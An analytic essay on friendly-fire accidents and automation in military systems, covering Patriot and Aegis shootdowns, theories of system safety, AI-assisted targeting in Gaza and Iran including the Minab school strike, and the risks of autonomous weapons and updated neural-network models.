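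High-reliability theory is also easy to defend against contrary evidence. After an accident, investigators can usually find someone who ignored a small failure, so a defender of the theory can say that the organisation was not highly reliable. A fair test would rate crews on these habits before they deploy. If the highly rated crews then fired on friendly aircraft in realistic exercises as often as the others, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

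### Do the faults come with the equipment?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks both sides confuse safety with reliability. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), she and her colleagues argue that a system can be dangerous even if every part works. Safety depends on constraints on how the parts, including the people, behave together. Echo battery's launchers, for example, fired as their designers intended, but the system lacked a constraint to prevent anyone from starting an engagement with an order that sounded like preparation.

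In Leveson's method, designers start with the accidents they want to prevent and work out the constraints needed to prevent them. For each constraint, they ask who enforces it and how that person would find out that it had failed. For example, one constraint is that the crew must know when its IFF is unreliable. On the *Gettysburg*, nobody enforced this constraint when the watch changed.

Her *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) applies the method to a friendly-fire case. In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Controllers aboard a radar aircraft were responsible for both groups but did not warn the fighters. Over about three years, the Army and the Air Force had each adapted their procedures in ways that made sense for their own work, until the helicopters and the fighters used different radio frequencies and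 IFF codes. Together, these changes removed the constraint that was supposed to keep the two groups aware of each other.

The weakness of this approach is that, after an accident, an analyst can nearly always name a constraint that would have prevented it. The approach would be more convincing if analysts listed a system's missing constraints in advance. If most later accidents had causes that were not on the list, that would be evidence against the approach.

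In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding blames the missing constraints on the "waterfall" model of buying software, in which the military writes down its requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its future operators try it only near the end. By then it is too late or too expensive to change the basic design. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that traced 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage.

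His best evidence comes from Aegis. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the main contractor, RCA, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. He recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it, but Aegis went to sea without the indicator, and the crew of the *Vincennes* had to compare altitude readings in their heads. Jaffe says the Navy reviewed the software requirements by reading a document and coming back for one meeting of a few hours. The Navy's 153-page report on the shootdown does not mention RCA.

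Ding contrasts this with Kessel Run, a US Air Force software team that develops its tools with constant feedback from users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, its flight-planning software had problems as the number of flights grew rapidly, and the team made several repairs within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was one mission, and that a failure in planning software is less dangerous than a failure in a weapon.

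Ding also chose three accidents and one success. These cases can show how poor feedback contributes to an accident, but not how often, because they leave out systems that the military bought in the same way and used without disaster. Other Aegis ships had the same displays as the *Vincennes* and did not shoot down airliners. Ding's view would be weaker if systems built with early and continuous feedback had as many accidents as the others.

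### What people knew before each shootdown

One way to compare these views is to check whether anyone knew about the faults beforehand. If Perrow is right, accidents should come mainly from combinations of faults that nobody expected, whereas the other views predict that there was usually a known problem somebody could have fixed.

| Shootdown | What someone already knew | What nobody seems to have foreseen |
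|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | Aegis did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing | A military IFF code from another aircraft would seem to come from the airliner |
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot could misclassify tracks, and Mode 4 IFF worked poorly | This aircraft's IFF would fail near a battery that had no data link |
| F/A-18C, 2003 | False missiles had appeared on the battalion's screens for weeks | The new standby rule would turn "ready" into an order to fire |
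| F/A-18F, 2024 | The cruiser's IFF and Link 16 had been failing for weeks | A watch that didn't know about the IFF fault would take over as the jets returned |

Every case has entries in both the middle and last columns. Perrow's theory explains the last column better than the middle one. *Machine Failing* similarly argues that the theory fits Patriot's false missile track of 2 April but not the Tornado shootdown, where the main weaknesses were familiar. Scharre uses the Tornado case to illustrate a normal accident, but also says that the IFF failure and the crew's automation bias were preventable.

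The middle column looks more damning in hindsight than it would have at the time. A warship or missile battery always has many known defects, and nobody can tell in advance which will matter. But some of these faults had repeatedly caused problems beforehand, as Mode 4 had in training exercises. Fixing the known faults would probably have prevented most of these four accidents, although some other combination of faults could still have caused another accident.

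### Did the Navy manage Aegis better than the Army managed Patriot?

Many writers on autonomous weapons say that better organisation has prevented such accidents. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes how two very different organisations, the US Army and Navy, use similar air-defence systems, Patriot and Aegis. The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained its crews through drills. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify a track, and they can do so by hand even in an automatic setting. They can also automate individual tasks, such as sending identification friend-or-foe (IFF) queries within a chosen area, labelling tracks or removing clutter from the screen.

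Some of CSET's evidence is weaker than it looks. CSET quotes a 1991 Navy training manual as a sign of healthy distrust, because it warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and advises getting as many air units as possible to examine a contact that does not reply. But the same passage says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The manual therefore encouraged crews to doubt the equipment only when they had time. Otherwise they were to treat a missing reply as evidence of an attack, much as the *Gettysburg*'s crew did in 2024.

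Not every Aegis officer was comfortable using the system either. *Machine Failing* cites a Newsweek investigation in which a colleague said that a tactical officer on the *Vincennes* used his screen to hold sticky notes.

CSET qualifies its praise by pointing to the *Vincennes*, but it does not discuss the *Gettysburg*. With both included, Patriot and Aegis each have two well-documented shootdowns. Even if the two systems had been equally exposed to friendly and civilian aircraft, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their accident rates would run from about 1/14 to 14, so either service could be many times safer than the other. Their exposure also differed greatly. The Patriot batteries spent a month in 2003 under skies crowded with friendly aircraft, while Aegis ships have been at sea since the 1980s, often with few friendly aircraft nearby. Comparing the number of deaths is no better,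 because it depends mostly on whether the aircraft was a fighter or an airliner.

The wrong label came from the computer in both Patriot shootdowns and from the crew in both Aegis shootdowns. An officer on the *Vincennes* tagged the airliner as an F-14, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew decided that "unknown" tracks were cruise missiles. The Navy's approach may therefore protect against the computer's mistakes better than against the crew's, although four cases are too few to be confident.

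In civil aviation, CSET explains that Airbus builds in limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing warns pilots but lets them override the warning. Both manufacturers have good safety records. One of the worst failures came when Boeing departed from its approach by adding software to the 737 Max that could act on the controls, and did not explain it well enough to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

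This suggests that whether people know what the machine will do matters more than whether the person or the machine has the final say. The Patriot standby rule had a defect similar to that of Boeing's software, since it changed the effect of a familiar order and not everyone understood the change.

The comparison between the Army and the Navy shows that the technology did not force the Army to make automatic fire the default or to put a newly trained lieutenant in charge of a battery. But there is no good evidence that the Navy's choices have made accidents rarer.

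### More approval and more people

The Defense Science Board's main remedy for Patriot was to give operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. The board recommended this even though Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. The board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

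The board also thought that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, and it expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time. Crews would therefore have the least opportunity to use their extra control in the kind of war the board expected. *Machine Failing* adds that even experienced operators in 2003 would have had little time or information with which to overrule the computer. The board's remedy therefore depends on its other recommendations, to repair IFF and connect the batteries to a better air picture, because operators would otherwise have to make an extra decision without better information.

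Requiring Air Force approval for every shot was a stricter remedy. Hawley's doubts about it are well founded for ballistic missiles, since a missile falling at 1.7 kilometres a second travels 17 kilometres for every ten seconds spent seeking approval by radio. Approval makes more sense for aircraft, because they are slower and the approving officer is more likely to know which friendly flights are in the area.

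The obvious compromise is to require approval for shots at aircraft and supposed anti-radiation missiles, but not for shots at ballistic missiles. This rule would not protect an aircraft that the computer mislabels as a ballistic missile. It might have saved the Tornado if the battery's radio relay had worked quickly enough, but it would not have saved Lieutenant White, because the crew that killed him believed they were firing at a ballistic missile.

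The Army experimented with a larger command post, the Fire Coordination Center, so that a team with more information would make the decision. More people can watch more sources, but they also have more to tell one another, and the number of pairs who may need to talk rises from one with two operators to 45 with ten. On the *Vincennes*, the false altitude reached the captain through a similar network of spoken reports. Extra members also add little protection if the whole team relies on the same faulty IFF, as on the *Gettysburg*. A larger team helps most when someone in it has a separate source, such as a direct line to the friendly aircraft's controllers.

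### Training and certification

How long operators stay in the job may matter more than the length of their training course. Suppose that an operator needs three years to become competent, in line with Hawley's estimate, and that people arrive and leave at a steady rate. Only one in four operators is competent at any time if each stays for four years, compared with five in eight if each stays for eight. The Army could keep operators longer without changing its courses, but soldiers would spend much of their careers on one system, and the Army would have to promote them for doing so. Fewer people in other posts would also have Patriot experience.

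Another proposal is to certify that people and machines perform well together before anyone relies on them. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, suggested "meaningful human certification" in 2019 as an alternative to the usual demand for "meaningful human control". *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Its reasoning, which resembles Ding's, is that the conditions for human oversight are "largely fixed" once a weapon is in service.

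Certification could expose a bad combination of crew and equipment quite cheaply, but proving that a combination is good is much harder. To show with 95% confidence that a new system and its crews would do better than Patriot's 2003 rate of one loss in about 20,500 sorties, testers would need roughly 61,000 realistic simulated sorties without a single loss:

3 × 20,500 ≈ 61,000

They could manage with fewer by concentrating on difficult cases, such as aircraft with broken transponders. But they would have to estimate how common those cases are in war, which the services got wrong before 2003. *Machine Failing* also notes that missile defence systems need very different software settings in field tests than in real use.

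Ding's remedy also conflicts with certification. He wants developers to keep changing software in response to users, but a certificate applies only to the version that testers examined. A fix that takes 12 hours to write might need months of new testing. CSET suggests that users may need to requalify as a system changes. That would help, although a crew in combat can't easily stop for an examination.

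The most useful certificate would probably specify the conditions in which a crew and its system can be trusted, as ARI proposes, rather than just record that they had passed. For instance, it could allow automatic fire against ballistic missiles only when a battery has a working data link. The drawback is that a crew that lost its link during a real attack would have to choose between breaking the rule and firing too late.

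### How much of the problem is automation?

Friendly fire can also happen when a pilot chooses the target. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake. All six crew members ejected and survived.

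The phrase suggests missiles fired from the ground, but people familiar with the incident soon told reporters otherwise. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal reporter's account, based on three sources, that a single F/A-18 had fired three missiles as Iranian drones approached. According to Air Data News, neither Central Command nor Kuwait has publicly confirmed the type of aircraft or weapon involved.

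If the reports are right, the safeguards that failed were mostly human. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should interrogate the other aircraft's IFF and, without a friendly reply, identify it by eye. He added that the lack of a reply alone would not justify shooting. The Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before. The crew of the *Vincennes* had also been expecting an attack.

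In the reported sequence, the pilot shot down three friendly jets in a row without stopping after the first mistake, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew did not stop after their first mistake either. This also weakens Scharre's argument that people in the loop kept the Patriot accidents from turning into mass fratricide. He writes that the operators regained control once they saw that something was wrong, whereas a fully autonomous weapon could keep firing at friendly forces until it ran out of ammunition. But people stop only when they realise that they are wrong, and an explosion where they expected one gives them no reason to think so. A person is still likely to stop sooner than an autonomous weapon with no supervisor, because somebody can reach them by radio.

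An American F-16 also went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, after Iranian drone and missile attacks. The pilot ejected and is in good condition. Two days later, Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, as Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports. The Pentagon's chief spokesman said the department would now use this term instead of "friendly fire".

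These cases, like the Black Hawk shootdown of 1994, show that friendly fire can happen without a computer that classifies targets or fires by itself. But automated classification was essential to two of the four accidents. In the two Patriot shootdowns, the crews would have had no missile to shoot at if the computer had not reported one. Fighters also use automated radars, IFF and missile seekers, any of which could have contributed to the losses in 2026.

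The armed forces do not publish how often crews with and without automation mistake friendly aircraft for enemies, including the times when nobody fires. Researchers would need those figures to say whether automation makes friendly fire more or less common overall. Even for the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, and its full report remains classified.

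Much less is public about the 2026 losses. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on, what the Kuwaiti pilot saw, or whether anyone on the ground directed him to the target. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that Central Command's finding about the F-16 is preliminary and that a full investigation is under way. Central Command has not said whether a missile hit the jet, what type of aircraft targeted it, or whether that aircraft had a pilot on board.

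## Do the same failures occur when AI proposes or recognises targets?

An air defence crew responds to whatever comes towards it, but armed forces also use AI to find things to attack. Some programs search intelligence records and propose targets for people to approve. Others run inside a weapon and recognise a target after launch, sometimes with nobody watching.

A person who approves targets proposed by AI is in much the same position as a Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode, and can just as easily trust a wrong recommendation or lack the information to check it. But the AI doesn't launch anything, so an order like "ready" can't cause it to fire. Most of the targets also aren't about to hit anyone, so the approver should have more time to decide.

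When the weapon itself recognises the target, no operator is there to defer to the machine when it fires. Any human mistake comes earlier, when someone misjudges what the weapon will encounter after launch. The weapon can still misclassify an object, as Patriot did with the Tornado, and people may have no time to correct it. It also has less information for identifying objects on the ground, because vehicles such as buses don't carry transponders as airliners do.

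### When the number of targets sets the pace

A missile's speed limits how long a Patriot crew can think. People who approve targets for an air campaign have to divide their working time among the targets instead:

minutes per target = (reviewers × minutes each works) / (targets × checks per target)

Suppose that 20 reviewers each work ten hours a day, which gives them 12,000 minutes between them.

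| Targets per day | One check per target | Two checks per target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 5,000 | 2.4 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

The United States worked on this scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. If one of the 20 reviewers in the example had checked each target, that reviewer would have had 12 minutes per target on the first day and about 35 on an average day.

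A higher pace produces more wrong targets and leaves less time to catch each one. Suppose that 1% of proposed targets are wrong, and that a two-hour check catches 90% of those but a 12-minute check catches only 20%. At 100 targets a day, with two hours for each, an average of 0.1 wrong targets a day get through. At 1,000 a day, with 12 minutes for each, the average is eight, so ten times as many targets lead to 80 times as many wrong strikes.

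Commanders can avoid this by adding reviewers or striking fewer targets, but a Patriot crew can't. Waiting is risky when the target is a mobile launcher that may drive away, or a headquarters whose staff will leave once the war starts, but much less so when it is a warehouse. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites a report that by July the head of US Central Command was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. If so, the Americans could have taken a few more days over many of the fixed sites without losing much.

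Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the time for review is "exceedingly small". But speed can also protect people in tasks that don't involve reviewing targets. Brennan reports that AI cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

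### Twenty seconds per person

Israeli officers in Gaza reportedly spent far less than 12 minutes on a target. +972 Magazine's investigation *'Lavender'* (April 2024) describes a system that marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its sources said that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. Until then, the army had allowed assassinations only when a thorough assessment showed that the target was a senior Hamas operative (Fortune, 2024).

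Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone. In an extract published by Longreads (2024), one source describes the human reviewers as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Spending an hour on each name would have taken 20 people about a year.

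The check also tested the wrong thing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) relays the investigation's figure of a 10% error rate, and gives the examples of someone who shared a name with a Hamas member and someone who had inherited a phone number. A man listed because he had a militant's old phone number would pass a check that he was male, however long it took. The Patriot crew had a similar problem when they interrogated the Tornado's silent transponder a second time. If the 10% applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the list is not a count of people the army attacked.

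The army denies that the machine made the decisions. According to the Inquirer, the army says the data is only advisory and people make the key choices. Even if officers have the formal authority to refuse a target, this could leave the complaint about 20 seconds unanswered, because they may have no way to tell which targets to refuse.

The evidence against the army also has limits. It comes from six unnamed intelligence sources. According to The Conversation, a parallel report in the Guardian used the same sources, so it isn't independent confirmation. The strongest claims concern the first weeks of the war and may not describe later practice.

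### Maven and the school in Minab

The main American system, the Maven Smart System made by the software company Palantir, helps plan strikes as well as list targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture, then identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested how to do it. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

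Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven, but accounts of its role differ. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Officials insist that people approved every target, according to Newser, but current and former defence officials worried that analysts could not keep information up to date at that pace.

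On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Other counts are higher, including at least 175 in a U.S. Senate (2026) letter to the defence secretary.

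The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base next door. Just Security reports that it became physically separate sometime between 2013 and 2016, with a fence, three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still listed it as part of the base. Central Command officers reportedly used that data to set the strike's coordinates without checking it against recent images.

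An American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, the analyst's note went into a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Like the isolated Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the people who prepared the strike therefore lacked information that someone on their own side had.

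### Was AI to blame?

All these accounts agree that the data was out of date, but they disagree about how much AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human one. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said the same.

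His sources described how such a site becomes a target. Analysts choose it in advance from intelligence and satellite images, and it joins a list that the United States has compiled over decades. Military lawyers examine the list. People review the site again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. Nothing in the old record looked odd, so a reviewer who saw only that record would have had little reason to ask for the comparison.

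Later reports give AI a larger role. Crust News relays a Bloomberg report from October that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, old images and overreliance on AI. According to the Chinese summary, the overreliance was that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence about a target. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

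Both statements could be true. If staff thought Maven was checking the age of the data, and Palantir never meant it to, nobody was checking. Some people at Central Command apparently assumed that Maven would catch their mistakes, the reverse of the Army's assumption before 2003 that Patriot operators would catch the computer's.

Sources also disagree about who or what first proposed the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, whereas Albergotti's sources thought it had probably come from the existing list. Maven could have recommended a site already on the list. In that case, the strike might well have gone ahead without any AI, and relying on Maven would have deprived the Americans of a chance to catch the mistake but would not have created it.

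The later reports deserve more weight on what the investigators concluded, because the March accounts came out before the investigation had finished. But the later reports are still leaks from unnamed officials. Records of what Maven displayed, who looked at the target and what they asked for would settle much of the argument.

Haste on the first day is a weak explanation for Minab. The base had been a known site for years, and nearly seven years passed between the analyst's note and the strike. Keeping the list current would not have needed many people. Spending an hour a year on each of 13,000 targets would take about seven full-time analysts. Spending a full working day on each would take nearly 60, a modest number for a force preparing to strike all 13,000 targets.

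One remedy is for software to compare databases automatically, which might have matched the 2019 note with the target. Showing every approver the date of the newest image that anyone had checked would also help. An approver who saw "2013" beside a target would know to look again, without having to guess what Maven had checked.

The official findings remain secret. According to KEYT, the investigators gave them to Central Command in April, and an official there attributed the later delay to failures that went back years. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that the head of Central Command told Congress in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Crust News, by October the document had been almost finished for months, and the defence secretary's advisers were holding it back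 until after the 3 November elections. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released it.

In a report published in September, a United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The US State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

Larry Lewis, who formerly advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. This is sensible, because a reviewer who never hears what a strike hit can't learn which proposals to doubt. However, a later check doesn't help the people who were in the building when it was hit.

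### When the weapon does the recognising

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre compares three weapons that attack enemy radars and could all use the same recognition software. The HARM is a homing missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar and that flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy is a loitering munition that circles over an area for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar when it finds one. The third is a hypothetical armed drone that searches alone for 8 to 24 hours, fires several missiles and returns.

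Suppose each weapon comes across six harmless radars an hour and its software mistakes one in 100 of them for an enemy radar. The drone carries four missiles and stays in the air for 24 hours.

| Weapon | Harmless radars it meets | Chance of at least one mistake | Most wrong targets it can hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | 0.45 | About 0.5% | 1 |
| Loitering munition | 15 | 14% | 1 |
| Autonomous armed drone | 144 | 76% | 4 |

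The software is equally accurate in every row of the table. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before anyone corrects it. This harm grows with how long and how widely a weapon can search and how much ammunition it carries. The table overstates the danger of the homing missile, which searches only a small area for a short time. It also doesn't account for the fact that a loitering munition stops searching once it finds a real target.

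In the example, each mistake happens by chance. But if the software always mistakes one common type of civilian radar for a military one, the drone will fire at the first four radars of that type it detects.

A pilot who fires a HARM can consider whether the particular radar being targeted stands next to a hospital, but someone who launches a Harpy can judge only whether attacking radars in that area is acceptable in general. A reusable drone can patrol before a war has begun, and Scharre warns that it might start the fighting by attacking a genuine enemy radar that nobody had decided to attack.

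A drone that needs a human's approval for each shot would do less damage. Scharre describes a version that sends a picture of each target to a controller, using only a modest radio link. After one bad shot, the controller can refuse the next. This works only if the controller learns that the shot was bad and the enemy has not jammed the link, and jamming is one of the main reasons to want an autonomous weapon.

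Commanders can also limit the search. Under the assumptions in the table, a drone that searches for two hours with one missile has about an 11% chance of a mistake and can hit only one wrong target. But it will miss enemy radars that switch on in the third hour. These limits make most sense where civilians or friendly forces are nearby, and they reduce the drone's effectiveness less when someone already knows roughly where the enemy radars are.

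Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", and he argued mainly from other kinds of accident. The loss of three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 does not supply the missing direct evidence. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) presents the loss as a warning about AI, but gives no evidence that software trained to recognise targets was involved.

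Outsiders might find it hard to recognise a real case. A loitering munition destroys itself along with its target, so investigators could not distinguish a recognition error from a bad decision to launch without its software and any images it transmitted.

### One error in many weapons

Copies of the same software make the same mistakes. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the International Date Line, their onboard computers all shut down, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not revealed the problem.

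Shared flaws change the risk even if the average number of mistakes stays the same. Suppose that 100 weapons each have a 1% chance of attacking a certain kind of civilian radar. If their errors are independent, one weapon will attack wrongly on average, and the chance that ten or more do so is less than one in ten million. If the weapons instead share any flaw that causes the error, so that either all of them attack or none do, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 attack.

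Scharre thinks people are safer in this respect because they differ, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This is true of people who have different information, but less true of crews who all learned the same drills or reviewers who all look at the same database. Two officers who check a target against the same old record will probably both approve it. Feldstein argues that because software that proposes targets does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a flaw in its design can cause outsized problems.

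One correction can repair every copy, as with the Navy's IFF software, but someone first has to notice the flaw and stop further launches. Scharre points out that Harpies already in the air may be impossible to recall. Sending a few weapons first and checking what they hit would reveal some flaws before the rest launch, but it would also warn the enemy. Using different recognition software in different weapons would also help, though it would cost more, and programs trained on the same pictures might still make the same mistakes.

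### Supervising a model that learned from examples

Engineers wrote down Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, so an instructor could tell crews which aircraft might match them. Many newer systems use neural networks, which learn from large numbers of examples instead of following written criteria. Their designers may not be able to predict which objects the networks will misidentify.

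The mistakes can also look strange to a person. Scharre describes a 2015 study in which image recognition networks that generally performed about as well as people identified what looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. A supervisor therefore can't predict a network's errors by asking what would confuse a person. The researchers had looked for images that would fool the networks, so the study doesn't show how often such errors happen by chance.

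Confidence scores can mislead in ordinary conditions too. Suppose that developers test a model on pictures of which half show tanks, and that nine in ten of the objects it scores at 90% really are tanks. The evidence behind such a score then favours a tank by nine to one. On a road where only one vehicle in 100 is a tank, the odds that a vehicle with this score is a tank are

(1 × 9) : 99 = 1 : 11

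or about 8%. The model has not got any worse. Developers can correct the score if they know how common tanks are on that road, but in war they often won't, and the number may change within a day.

Accuracy figures hide similar differences. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. Newer models may do much better, but an operator who knows only the average will still trust the system too much in fog. A Ukrainian drone developer told the same outlet that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of all targets because the rest are camouflaged. Lowering the threshold for identifying a half-hidden vehicle as a target would find more of them, but would also lead to more mistaken attacks on civilian vehicles such as tractors.

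Language models add another problem because their summaries can leave out important information. Albergotti says that Claude's job in Maven was to scan and summarise documents quickly. If a summary omits a sentence about a school, the reviewer sees nothing to question. There is no report that this happened at Minab, where the crucial note was in a separate system. Linking each summary to its source documents would let reviewers check for omissions, but reading those documents would use up the time that the summary saved.

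The software behind a familiar screen can also change. In October 2026, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI without any operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). The work may well have continued without interruption, but users who had learned where the old model tended to fail could not assume that the new one would fail in the same places.

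Reviewers can miss more mistakes for a while after a model improves. Suppose that the old version gets 50 of 1,000 objects wrong, and experienced reviewers catch 80% of these errors because they know what to look for, so they miss ten. The new version gets only 40 wrong, but 20 of those are objects that the old version got right. If reviewers catch 80% of the familiar errors and 20% of the new ones, they miss 4 + 16 = 20, twice as many as before.

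A status display can show that a model is working normally without showing which mistakes it tends to make. Before an update, developers could run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past cases and show reviewers where they disagree. In this example, if the only choice is between "target" and "not a target", the versions would disagree on 50 cases, few enough to study in an afternoon. The comparison would not reveal the 20 objects that both versions get wrong, or mistakes on objects unlike those in the past cases.
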